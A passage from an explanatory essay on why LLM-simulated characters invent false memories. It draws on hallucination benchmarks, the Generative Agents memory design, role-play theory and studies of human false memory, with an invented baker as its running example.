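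A detection signal can even push the reply the wrong way. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction in a model's activations that perfectly separated invented entities from real ones. Yet when asked "Capital of Norlandia?", a question about an invented country, the model still gave about 99% probability in a late layer to "Nor", the start of the country's name. The rest of the activation there was typically about twelve times as large as the detection signal, and the signal lowered the scores of tokens that would begin a refusal. So even a perfect probe for Ana's invented lunches would not guarantee a way to stop the model from inventing them, though software outside the model could still use the probe's output to block the reply.

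### Hallucination rates in late 2026

If current models have a usable check on correctness, it should affect when they abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for the testing company Artificial Analysis. The company's launch announcement in November 2025 reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In October 2026, the company released version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

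Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it abstains on. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other 10 wrong has a rate of 100%. One that answers 40 correctly, gets 6 wrong and abstains on 54 has a rate of 10%.

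The lowest rates on the current leaderboard are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones) is 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, or roughly 69% of those it failed to get right.

The same arithmetic gives Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, about 59% correct answers and 5% incorrect ones. It skipped or only partly answered most of the rest. It probably abstained mostly where it would have been wrong, which requires some signal of what it knows. If it had abstained at random, it would presumably have known most of the skipped answers too, and could have scored above 90% by answering everything, which no model comes close to doing. The difference between Carbon and Fable suggests that using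 such a signal well is a separate skill from knowing a lot.

Results on a second benchmark are much less favourable, though the models tested were older. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model then asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested models had to cite sources for their factual claims. Outside programming, an automated judge took up to five claims from each reply, looked up the cited sources and read them where possible. A claim counted as a hallucination if the cited source was wrong or did not support it.

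Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning went from 53.8% to 38.2%. These models date from late 2025, and several newer generations have followed. The results on questions about research papers show which errors web search removed:

| Model | Web search | Wrong or missing source | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
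| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, the models mostly cited real papers but still often misreported what the papers contained. The judge is also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

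In the tasks that required citations, errors became more common in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. In programming, the error rate fell in later turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the questions becoming narrower.

The two benchmarks give such different numbers largely because their rates have different denominators. Outside programming, *HalluHard* divides unsupported claims by all the claims its judge could check, so supported claims lower the rate and abstentions don't affect it. *AA-Omniscience* excludes correct answers from its rate and counts abstentions, which lower it. The tasks also differ, since a short question has one answer that the model can give or withhold, whereas a long reply with citations contains many details, each of which can be wrong.

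Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and struggled more with the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that obscure items appear in the training data just enough to make a guess worthwhile. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* describes models filling in the missing specifics with the most likely details. Both the training view and the known-name account would predict this pattern. On the known-name account, a slightly familiar title could suppress a refusal without supplying the answer.

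### From famous names to Ana's Tuesday

Most of this evidence concerns facts a model learned in training, whereas a simulated person needs a check on memories supplied in the prompt. When the neighbour asks what Marco said, the model has to determine whether the prompt contains the answer, and the software has to ensure that the prompt matches what happened to Ana. If retrieval leaves an event out of the prompt, no internal signal can reveal it unless the model can infer it from the rest of the prompt.

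Familiarity with a name could even make the check fail. A persona based on a famous composer might activate known-answer features whenever someone mentions the composer's name, even in a question about a lunch that no source records. That would repeat the Karpathy error. For an invented baker, the names are mostly unfamiliar to the model, but bakers and markets are familiar. It is unknown whether that kind of familiarity also suppresses a refusal.

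Another doubt is whether the default refusal still works when the model is told to play a character, which Lindsey and colleagues did not test. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "can't answer" features depended partly on the format of a conversation with the assistant, and without that format the model invented Batkin's sport. A game usually sends its prompt through the same chat format but instructs the model to reply as someone else.

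Some research does examine whether an answer is in the prompt. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* describes 2023 work that found signs that models encode whether a question is answerable even while they invent an answer. The unanswerable questions in this research usually come with a passage that lacks the answer, much as Ana's prompt lacks the rest of her conversation.

Behavioural tests suggest that the best current models can often notice such an absence. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) used 204 questions to try to get models to report a metric that a long document did not contain. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, avoided this every time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.1% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.8 did so only 81.4% of the time. A missing metric is a simpler case than a missing memory, though, because nobody expects the model to play a character who would know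 the metric.

The artificial worlds of *HalluWorld* are closer to a simulation, since the model has to keep track of what it has observed. On the twelve hardest settings of its grid world, selected because many models failed there, the best model, OpenAI's o3, hallucinated 15.5% of the time. Extra reasoning helped little in *HalluWorld*, lowering Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 19.5% to 17.8%.

Neither benchmark measures internal signals, and none of the internal studies above tested whether a model distinguishes events that happened to its character from events it is inventing for that character. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the awareness they found may be specific to recalling facts and may not extend to other kinds of self-knowledge. Han and colleagues' *CHARM* experiment found a similar gap in role-play, where models recognised the limits of a character's knowledge but did not keep to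 them. However, the experiment measured this by asking the models, and its questions were about what a character could know about the world, not what had happened to it. The internal check is therefore a reasonable hypothesis for Ana, but there is no direct evidence for it.

### What would decide between this view and the training view

The two views are compatible on many points, since training can explain why a model answers when it should abstain even if it has a signal that it should. They disagree about what an already trained model lacks. If the model has a check but underuses it, moving a cutoff or strengthening a signal should reduce false recollections without new training, while losing few true ones. If the model has no such signal for a character's past, those adjustments would only make it abstain more often on everything.

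A researcher could test this with a few hundred invented characters whose lives a program logs completely. Each question would appear in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt contained the relevant memory. The researcher would train a probe on some characters and test it on others, in different settings and with different kinds of events. The probe would have to beat both the model's own output margin and a classifier given only the text, since *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* shows how easily a probe can seem to detect more than it does.

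The next step would be to strengthen the signal. If Ana then said "I don't remember" about the lunch but still reported that Marco is looking for work, that would be good evidence that the model has a check it doesn't use reliably. If the probe worked but this intervention failed, as it might, given the Norlandia result, the information would be present but developers would need training or outside software to use it. If the probe worked only after the model had been rewarded for abstaining, the training view would explain the results better, because the reward would have created the check.

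## The view that a good memory store keeps a persona consistent

People who build simulated characters often think a character misremembers its past mainly because the relevant events never reach the prompt. On this view, a system that records everything and retrieves the right entries should keep the character consistent.

The best-known case for this view is Park, O'Brien and colleagues' *Generative Agents* (2023). The researchers populated a small game town called Smallville with 25 characters, all run by gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. That model is now several generations old, so its error rates are out of date, but the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches the design and describes it as widely adopted.

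### From an event to a reply

Each character begins as one paragraph of text. John Lin's describes a pharmacy shopkeeper who lives with his wife Mei and son Eddy and knows his neighbour Yuriko Yamamoto well. The software splits the paragraph at its semicolons and saves each piece as a memory. The persona is therefore part of the memory store, and the software's running summary of who John is can change as new memories accumulate.

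The store, which Park and colleagues call the memory stream, is a list of entries in plain English. Each entry has timestamps for its creation and its most recent retrieval. Most entries are observations of what the character did or saw nearby, some as minor as "The refrigerator is empty".

When a character has to act or speak, the software scores every entry:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

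- **Recency** starts at 1 and falls by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the software last retrieved the entry. It is about 0.89 after a day and 0.79 after two.
- **Importance** is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives the entry when the software saves it. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking a crush on a date got 8.
- **Relevance** measures how close the entry is in meaning to the current situation. The software turns both texts into lists of numbers (embeddings) and takes the cosine of the angle between them.

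The software rescales the recency, importance and relevance scores to run from 0 to 1. Park and colleagues set all the weights α to 1. The highest-scoring entries that fit go into the prompt.

Suppose that Ana, the invented baker, now has a longer record, and that on Thursday the neighbour asks what she and Marco talked about. Four of her entries might have these rescaled scores:

| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
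|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fire broke out at the mill (Wednesday) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Ana met Marco at the market (Tuesday) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Marco is looking for work (Tuesday) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Ana took bread out of the oven (just now) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If the prompt had room for only two entries, the model would receive the ones about the fire and the meeting but not the one thing Marco said. Doubling the weight on relevance would put both entries about Marco at the top. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that a subtle change in memory weighting, or a single word in a persona, can fundamentally alter how an agent behaves. This supports the builders' belief that memory design matters, but it also means a character's consistency can depend on weights chosen without a strong reason.

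Characters could not generalise from observations alone. A student called Klaus Mueller, when asked whom he would most like to spend an hour with, picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he often passed but hardly spoke to. Park and colleagues so added reflections. When the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the software gave the model the 100 latest entries and prompted it for the three most salient questions those entries could answer. The software then retrieved memories for each question and prompted the model for five insights and the numbers of the entries that supported them. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". With reflections, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

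The software stores each reflection as a new memory with pointers to the entries the model cited, so someone who doubts a reflection can look up those entries. But the architecture has no step that checks whether the entries support the reflection, and later reflections can build on earlier ones.

Plans go into the same store. Without them, the model had Klaus eat lunch at 12:00 and again at 12:30 and 1:00, since lunch is plausible at each of those times. The software has the model sketch the day in five to eight parts, then divide those into hours and finally into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes.

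To generate each line of a conversation, the software retrieves the speaker's memories of the other person, has the model summarise them, and prompts it for the speaker's next line using that summary and the dialogue so far. This often works. For example, Eddy told his father, John, one morning that he was writing a piece of music for class and having a lot of fun with it. When Eddy's mother, Mei, asked about him a little later, John repeated both facts correctly.

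### What 100 evaluators judged

Park and colleagues interviewed the characters at the end of two simulated days, using 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. For example, "Who is running for mayor?" tested memory, and "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?" tested reactions.

Each of 100 evaluators watched a replay of one character's life and could read its whole memory stream. They then saw one question from each category and ranked the five answers to each from most to least believable. Four of the answers came from versions of the software with different access to the memory stream. A crowdworker who had watched the same replay wrote the fifth in the character's voice. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system related to the Elo ratings used in chess.

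| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without memory. If the researchers used TrueSkill's default settings, the ratings imply that the full architecture would beat the version without memory in about 93% of comparisons, the crowdworkers in about 88%, and the version without reflections in about 69%. The win over the crowdworkers is less impressive than it may look because Park and colleagues meant them as a check on basic competence, not as the best a person could do, and other workers had to redo four of the 25 sets of answers.

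The ratings measure believability. Evaluators could look up what had happened, but nobody asked them to mark answers as true or false, so an answer that added an invented detail to a true memory could outrank a plainer one that was entirely correct.

Some of the gain came from accurate recall. An animator called Abigail Chen denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv Patel until she had access to her observations, when she described his enthusiasm for poetry and art. Maria said she did not know what Wolfgang might like for his birthday, but suggested books on mathematical music composition when she had access to her reflections. In both cases the agent with less memory said it didn't know instead of inventing an answer, which counts against the simplest form of the training view.

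### Where Smallville's characters went wrong

Park and colleagues did check some answers against the record, in a separate test of how news and friendships spread through the town. At the start, only Isabella Rodriguez knew about her Valentine's Day party, and only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor. Two days later, 13 characters knew about the party and eight knew about Sam. The researchers searched the memory stream of everyone who claimed to know and found the conversation in which they had heard the news, so none of them had made it up.

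The researchers also asked each character whether it knew each of the others. Six of the 453 answers (1.3%) were hallucinated. The 453 is probably the number of times a character said yes, since a full round of these questions would produce 600 answers and the researchers checked the affirmative ones.

That is a low rate for a 2022 model, but the question is easy. It names the person and needs only a yes or no, and by the end most of the characters did know each other. For open questions, which left more room for error, the paper gives examples from the interviews but no rate.

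| Character | Reply | What the record contained | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella | Sam is running for mayor and will "make an announcement tomorrow" | Sam's candidacy, but no announcement | The model added a detail while composing the reply |
| Yuriko | Her neighbour Adam Smith wrote *Wealth of Nations* | A neighbour with that name | The model used what it had learned in training about the 18th-century economist |
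| Tom | He will discuss the election with Isabella at her party, if there is one | Both the planned discussion and the news of the party | Retrieval returned the plan and missed the news |
| Rajiv | He hasn't been following the election closely | He had heard that Sam was running | Retrieval probably missed the entry |

Tom's reply sounds the strangest of the four, but it is the most honest. His prompt contained a plan for a party and no sign that the party existed, and he reported exactly that. This is a memory error, though he recalled nothing false. Rajiv's reply may be true, since someone can hear about a candidate and still not follow the election.

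Better retrieval would have helped Tom and probably Rajiv, but not Isabella. Nothing in her memory store was missing or wrong, and the software had already found the relevant fact. The model then added to it, which is an embellishment in the strict sense.

Yuriko's error comes from a conflict between the record and the model's training. A fuller record could resolve that conflict, for example by stating what this Adam Smith does for a living. Park and colleagues suggest a similar fix for characters who walked into an occupied dorm bathroom. The characters did this because real dorm bathrooms usually hold several people, and calling this one a "one-person bathroom" would probably have stopped them. But a designer has to foresee each conflict to write an entry that prevents it.

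Park and colleagues write that the characters sometimes failed to recall events but "did not affirmatively claim to have experienced something they had not". This seems to conflict with the six hallucinated acquaintances, although the two findings come from different tests. The statement summarises the first author's reading of the interview answers, and the 1.3% comes from the questions about who knew whom. Claiming to know somebody is arguably not claiming a particular experience, but a Smallville character can know another only from its opening paragraph or from later events, so a false claim of acquaintance implies a past that isn't in the record. Isabella's "tomorrow" likewise implies that somebody had told her about an announcement. The statement is best read as meaning that Park and colleagues found no wholly invented experiences in these interviews, not that the architecture rules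 them out.

### A thousand interviewed people

Smallville's characters were fictional, so nobody could compare them with real counterparts. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made that comparison possible by simulating 1,052 real Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each person for two hours about their life story and views, and the participants' side of the transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

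This design puts the whole transcript into the prompt instead of searching it for relevant passages, so retrieval cannot miss anything a participant said. It also adds notes that the language model, GPT-4o, wrote earlier while posing as a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist or a demographer. For each question, the model first picks the expert whose notes are likely to help most, then predicts which of the listed options the participant would choose.

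The headline result is that the simulations were 85% accurate on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. This does not mean that they matched 85% of people's answers. Participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer 81.25% of the time. The simulations matched their first answers 68.85% of the time, and

68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

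The division is reasonable, because a model can hardly be expected to predict people's answers better than they reproduce them. But the figure needs a baseline. Random guessing would have matched 27% of answers, or about 0.33 on the same scale, and simulations given only age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71. The simulations based on interviews therefore scored about 0.14 higher than those based on demographics and ideology.

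*LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, the team's April 2026 revision, reduces the interview's advantage over demographics from 14 points to nine. Interviews alone now give 83%, only slightly more than the 82% from answers to other survey questions. Both together give 86%, and demographics alone give 74%.

None of these figures measures recollection. The survey questions don't cover what happened to the person on a given day, so a simulation could invent an entire childhood and still match the real person's answer on government spending. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a framework for judging AI copies of a personality, similarly describes the result as strong evidence about a "deliberately narrow facet" of likeness to the original person.

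When the researchers in the 2024 experiments randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. Accuracy on a test of memory would have fallen much further, because most of what the person had said about their life was gone. General attitudes apparently show up throughout an interview, so a fifth of it is enough to infer most of them.

A consistent simulation can also be less like the person it copies. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), people faced the same trade-off in two different forms and took the same stance both times in only 33% of cases. Predictions based on the full interview were consistent in 48% of cases, and they were no better than chance at identifying which people would be consistent. Extra consistency is usually welcome in a game character, but it is an error when a researcher wants to know how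 real people would answer.

Other teams can now run similar tests using public datasets such as *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which contains more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. But it too records people's answers rather than the events of their lives.

### What the view predicts

If the builders are right, false recollections should become rarer as storage, retrieval and the underlying models improve. In 2023, Park and colleagues expected better models to help, and also wrote that their agents would inherit any flaws in the underlying model.

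The role of the store has some good recent support. ReverieMem, the system that Tang and colleagues built for characters from novels, keeps each character's own account of the scenes it was in. It also labels every fact with the characters who could know it, and searches only the facts available to the one who is speaking. Here is how it did on their multiple-choice questions:

| System | Answered correctly | Declined correctly |
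|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 36.4% | 38.2% |
| Plain retrieval | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% |
| ReverieMem without the restriction | 55.0% | 49.8% |
| ReverieMem with random labels | 30.5% | 77.2% |

The last two rows used the same facts as the full system. Removing the restriction lowered the score by 31 points on questions a character should decline, and shuffling the labels made the system much worse at answering the others. So the gain came from correct information about who knew what, not just from storing more or refusing more. But the test does not cover an error like Isabella's, because every question concerned a fact in the novel, whereas no text mentioned Sam's announcement.

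*From Facts to Insights* (2026) reports that a memory system can even make up for using a much smaller model. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to write memories from the persona's point of view, so that a psychologist's store would record a client's late-night gaming as "behavioral fatigue". It beat systems driven by models with 685 billion parameters on role-playing quality. But role-playing quality is closer to believability than to accuracy. "Behavioral fatigue" is already an interpretation, and if it is wrong, even perfect retrieval will return a wrong interpretation.

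The evidence that better models will solve the problem on their own is weaker. Renze had newer models rewrite a sample of days from the invented memoir without access to records of Renze's life, and none of the scenes could be corroborated. When the models received excerpts from those records, the failure rate fell only to 83.3%. This partly supports the builders' view, because the records helped and newer models alone did not. The models had to produce an anecdote whether or not the excerpts contained a suitable one, so the exact rate may not apply to a character answering questions. Park, who now runs a company that simulates human behaviour, told Latent Space that current frontier models still fail to capture how people behave.

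The prediction is easier to test if errors are separated by cause. Errors like Tom's should nearly disappear once retrieval is good enough, or once the whole record fits in the prompt, as it did for the interviewed Americans. Errors like Yuriko's should become rarer as designers write fuller records and models learn to rely on the record over their training. Errors like Isabella's are the difficult case for this view. A researcher could measure them by placing every relevant memory in the prompt and counting the details the model still invents, because improving the store could not remove those.

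A better store also does little for the years before the simulation begins. Smallville's software recorded nearly everything its characters perceived for two days, but each character had only a paragraph about their earlier life. If somebody had asked Isabella about her first job, even perfect retrieval would have found no record of it.

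## The view that invention is part of playing a character

Much of what people call hallucination in a persona may be the kind of invention novelists use. A novelist who needed a first job for Isabella, the Smallville character, would make one up, and no reader would call it an error.

### A character with no fixed past

The best-known account of role-play in language models comes from Shanahan and colleagues, who compare a model to an improvising actor. The actor works out who the character is while playing it, rather than studying the character beforehand. Similarly, the text so far in a conversation fits many characters, and each new reply rules some out, so the model does not commit to one character at the start. Shanahan and colleagues call this a "superposition of simulacra", where a simulacrum is one of the characters the model could play. They take no position on whether the model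 represents these characters internally.

One can write the idea as a weighted average:

P(reply | text so far) = Σ P(character | text so far) × P(reply | character, text so far)

Suppose Ana's persona fits three bakers equally well: one who learned from her grandmother, one who started in a bakery at sixteen and one who went to cookery school. If the neighbour asks how she learned to bake, each answer has a probability of about a third. Once "my grandmother taught me" is in the text, the other two bakers become very unlikely, and later replies about her childhood should fit a grandmother who baked.

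Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions works the same way, with an object in place of the character. If the model has answered that the object is not alive and is smaller than a car, a teapot, a shoe and an umbrella are still possible, and each further answer narrows the possibilities. Regenerating the final reply can therefore produce an umbrella instead of a teapot. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a teaching app based on this example, likens the example to a "surprise version" of the game described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which the object emerges from the questions.

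A character may therefore have no past to recall wrongly until someone writes one down. If neither Ana's persona nor her memory store covers how she learned to bake, there is no fact that she could get wrong by saying "my grandmother taught me." Under the broad definition, her answer is still a false recollection because no record supports it. A defender of the role-play view would reply that the answer establishes her past and so cannot misreport it.

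### What happens when models play the game

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and thought it was unclear how far their account would hold after fine-tuning. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 chat and reasoning models from 2024 and 2025. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was a particular number, with 200 trials for each of the ten numbers. If a model picks a number before it is asked, "yes" is the correct answer to exactly one of the ten questions, so the proportions of "yes" answers across the ten questions should add up to 1.

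For 11 of the 17 models, they added up to less than 0.05. These models nearly always answered "no", which is the most likely answer to any single guess. A few totals were close to 1, probably by coincidence. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09 with ten numbers to choose from, 2.18 with three and 0 with thirty.

This supports the claim that the models had not fixed on anything. A longer version of twenty questions is evidence against the idea that their answers always leave some object possible. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions per game, such as whether its object was heavier than an elephant. It contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and only 13.5% of games reached the end without a contradiction. The researchers blame the lack of a fixed object. But when they named the object in the prompt at every step and also supplied the correct rankings by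 weight, size and so on, the share of games without a contradiction rose only to 27.5%, so writing the invention down helped this model but did not make it reliable.

When models did say "yes", they favoured seven. This complicates a test that Shanahan and colleagues proposed for distinguishing kinds of false statements. They argue that regenerating the reply should produce widely different answers if the model is making things up, but similar answers if it is playing an honest character and has outdated information. Their example of outdated information is a model trained before the 2022 World Cup that names France as the reigning champions. But invented answers can also be similar when they follow a stereotype. If Ana credits her grandmother in nine runs out of ten, this may only mean that grandmothers often teach baking in stories.

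### What invented details contribute

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, argue that invention is valuable because it is closely linked to storytelling. They define confabulation as an impulse to arrange the available information into a self-consistent story, even if this requires inventing plausible details. To test the link, they trained a classifier on Reddit posts to distinguish stories from other text. They used the probability it assigned to "story" as a measure of *narrativity*, from 0 to 1, and scored replies from three dialogue datasets already labelled for hallucination.

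| Collection | Hallucinated replies | Truthful replies | Who wrote the hallucinated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 | People |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 | People and older language models |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 | ChatGPT |

Hallucinated replies were more story-like in all three collections, but the difference nearly vanished in the only one where a chatbot wrote all of them. The link is also weak. In Sui and colleagues' regression on FaithDial and BEGIN, raising narrativity from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the chance that a reply counts as at least partly hallucinated from about 66% to 68%. More story-like replies also had higher coherence scores, though narrativity explained almost none of the variation (a pseudo-R² of 0.004).

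The FaithDial result could have a more mundane explanation. Its replies come from conversations based on Wikipedia passages, so any anecdote a speaker adds goes beyond the source. Sui and colleagues also say they have not shown that narrativity causes coherence or benefits users.

The evidence from simulated people is more relevant but more limited. In a short paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), N'yoma Diamond and Soumya Banerjee used Smallville-type agents to simulate how information and misinformation spread. Some hallucinations led to inaccurate and unrealistic behaviour. Others explained logical gaps that the designers had left by mistake, which made the simulation more realistic. This is plausible, because a designer who makes Ana a baker seldom writes down where she buys her flour. But the paper gives no counts, so it doesn't show whether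 the useful inventions outnumbered the harmful ones.

### The comparison with human memory

People also fill gaps when they remember. The review *State-Dependent Memory* credits the psychologist Frederic Bartlett with the most celebrated early work on this, and describes how people store fragments of an experience and unconsciously elaborate them with general knowledge. *Recovered memories of trauma* treats the resulting distortions as normal and even useful, because they enrich memories and keep them coherent. If Ana could repeat every conversation word for word, she would be unlike any real baker.

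But a person's reconstruction normally starts from something that happened, and the argument of *Defending the narrative self* depends on this difference. It defends life stories that select, interpret and reconstruct, but concedes that they would be suspect if people composed them the way an author composes literature. A model with nothing in its prompt about the rest of Tuesday's conversation is in the same position as the author.

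Researchers have also measured how often people form false memories of suggested childhood events that never happened. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, lists a study in which 25% of 24 adults came to recall at least something about being lost in a shopping mall. In a study of 51 students with other invented events, 26% recalled something and 12% had a full false memory. Plausibility also matters, since in one experiment 15% of participants formed at least a partial memory of being lost in a mall and none formed one of an enema. A simulated person who always or never accepts suggested childhood events is therefore a poor copy of a human being.

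A quicker laboratory test uses word lists. People who study "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often believe later that "sleep" was on the list. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave this test to GPT-4.1. It recognised every word it had studied, but it also accepted 11.4% of the related words that were not on the lists, compared with 5.3% of other unlisted words. Two small open-weight models accepted none of the related words. People accept about 55%, according to Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, so GPT-4.1 made the same kind of error as people, but about a fifth as often.

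Ray Barman and colleagues came much closer, at 58.3%, without asking a language model any questions. They used embeddings, as many memory stores do for search, and counted a word as remembered if it was similar enough to the studied words. They set the cutoff so that no unrelated word passed. Human-like confusion may therefore come more easily from searching a memory store than from reading a prompt. But a real store returns only entries that exist, so a bad search could give Ana a memory from the wrong Tuesday but could not by itself invent a lunch.

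In another of Cao and colleagues' experiments, which is closer to Ana's situation, GPT-4.1 read 980 pairings of made-up objects and locations, then judged whether it had seen particular pairings. When an object and a location had each appeared in only one pairing, it wrongly accepted 16.9% of new combinations. When each had appeared in 20 pairings, it wrongly accepted 52.5%, while still recognising nearly all the real ones. If Ana had many memories of Marco and many of the church, she might similarly agree that she had seen Marco at the church when she hadn't, even with every true memory in her prompt.

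Wang, Tomlin and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026). They gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks included repeating digits, retelling a short story and finding routes on a memorised map. By default the models were nearly perfect, and could repeat 20 digits while people averaged 6.88. Telling a model to imitate a human participant, or reminding it that people forget, had little consistent effect.

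Limiting the model's memory worked better. The researchers had it summarise the material in at most four entries and then answer from those alone. On the digit task, this raised one model's similarity to people by 0.61 on a scale where 1 means an identical distribution of scores.

The models' mistakes still differed from human ones. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71.2% of the time. The figure was 56.1% for models with only the reminder, because they often changed a digit or two in the middle of an otherwise perfect sequence, and 94.1% for models with four entries, because they often stopped early. A persona can therefore forget as much as a person does, but in a different way. The tasks also did not cover what models invent about a character's own life, where the comparison with people matters most for Ana. A game does not need her errors to match human ones, but a claim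 that they are human requires her to make the same kinds of errors as people, at the same rate.

### Inventions have to be kept

An improviser who says in the first scene that her grandmother taught her to bake shouldn't then say in the third that she learned at cookery school. Ana can contradict herself in the same way. The transcript preserves what she said during one conversation, but by the following week it will be gone unless the software has saved it.

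Some invented details never appear in the transcript. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) studies characters with something to hide, such as a simulated patient whose illness a medical student has to diagnose. It proves that a model that sees only the public conversation cannot both keep several illnesses possible and answer as if one had been chosen. Suppose the conversation fits both flu and pneumonia, and the student asks a question that the two illnesses require different answers to. The model receives the same text whichever illness the patient has, so it assigns the same probability to "yes" in both cases, and that probability cannot be right for both.

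To test this, the researchers copied each conversation after four turns. In one copy, they asked the patient to name its illness. In each of the others, they asked whether it had a specific illness that fit its answers so far. The patient passed if it had not already revealed its illness and if it confirmed the one it named and denied the rest. They did the same with secret words in Hangman. They used four open-weight models and ran 50 conversations for each combination of model, task and memory design. The table shows the range of pass rates across the four models.

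| What the model had | Hangman | Simulated patient |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| One of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| A private note, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The existing memory systems mostly failed because they stored what the speakers said, and the patient never named its illness. The private note was usually shorter than 100 tokens. The 18% figure is for Qwen3 32B, which tended to reveal the illness outright. Baldelli and colleagues also found the Hangman problem in the ordinary chat versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in late 2025.

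On the role-play view, then, a character may invent freely only once on each point. After the software has saved the detail that Ana's grandmother taught her to cook, "I learned at cookery school" contradicts her record, as any other false recollection would.

### Which of Ana's inventions this view can defend

The grandmother example supports this view best. Ana's persona specifies that she is a baker but not how she became one, and nobody else's history depends on the answer. If the software saves the reply and Ana stays consistent with it, it is hard to see what error anyone has made.

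"He looked so tired, poor man" is harder to defend. A real neighbour who knew Marco was out of work might well add it, and it resembles the elaboration that Bartlett studied. But it is also a claim about Marco's condition that day. If Marco's record shows that he was rested and cheerful, Ana is wrong, even if a human witness could have made the same mistake.

The wedding of Marco's sister goes further, because Ana is now inventing details of Marco's life. His persona might not include a sister. If the neighbour congratulates him, his model will have to either deny the wedding or make up a matching one. The lunch can count as gap-filling only if the software logged just the highlights of Ana's Tuesday, and even then the sister would have to fit Marco's record.

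The role-play view does not justify Ana's replies about the job at the mill and the bakery in Lisbon, which are bad role-play by Shanahan and colleagues' own account. In Ana's store, Marco is looking for work, and her persona has never left town. Unless Ana is lying, which nothing in her persona suggests, no character who fits the text so far would give either reply.

Saying "I don't remember what else he said" is good role-play, since people forget much of a conversation within two days. A model can play someone who has forgotten, as an improviser can, provided it doesn't invent the missing words when the neighbour asks again.

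## The view that false recollections undermine simulation as evidence

The memories Ana invents can make her less useful as a research subject even when they improve her as a character. The most critical view of simulated people is that false recollections make them poor evidence about real people, however believable they are.

The criticism comes largely from people who know agent-based models, in which researchers program many individuals and watch what they do as a group. Thomas Schelling's models of the early 1970s, for example, showed how segregation could arise from individuals' preferences about their neighbours. Traditional modellers write the decision rules themselves, so they can look up the rule behind an odd result, which they can't do when a language model makes the decisions.

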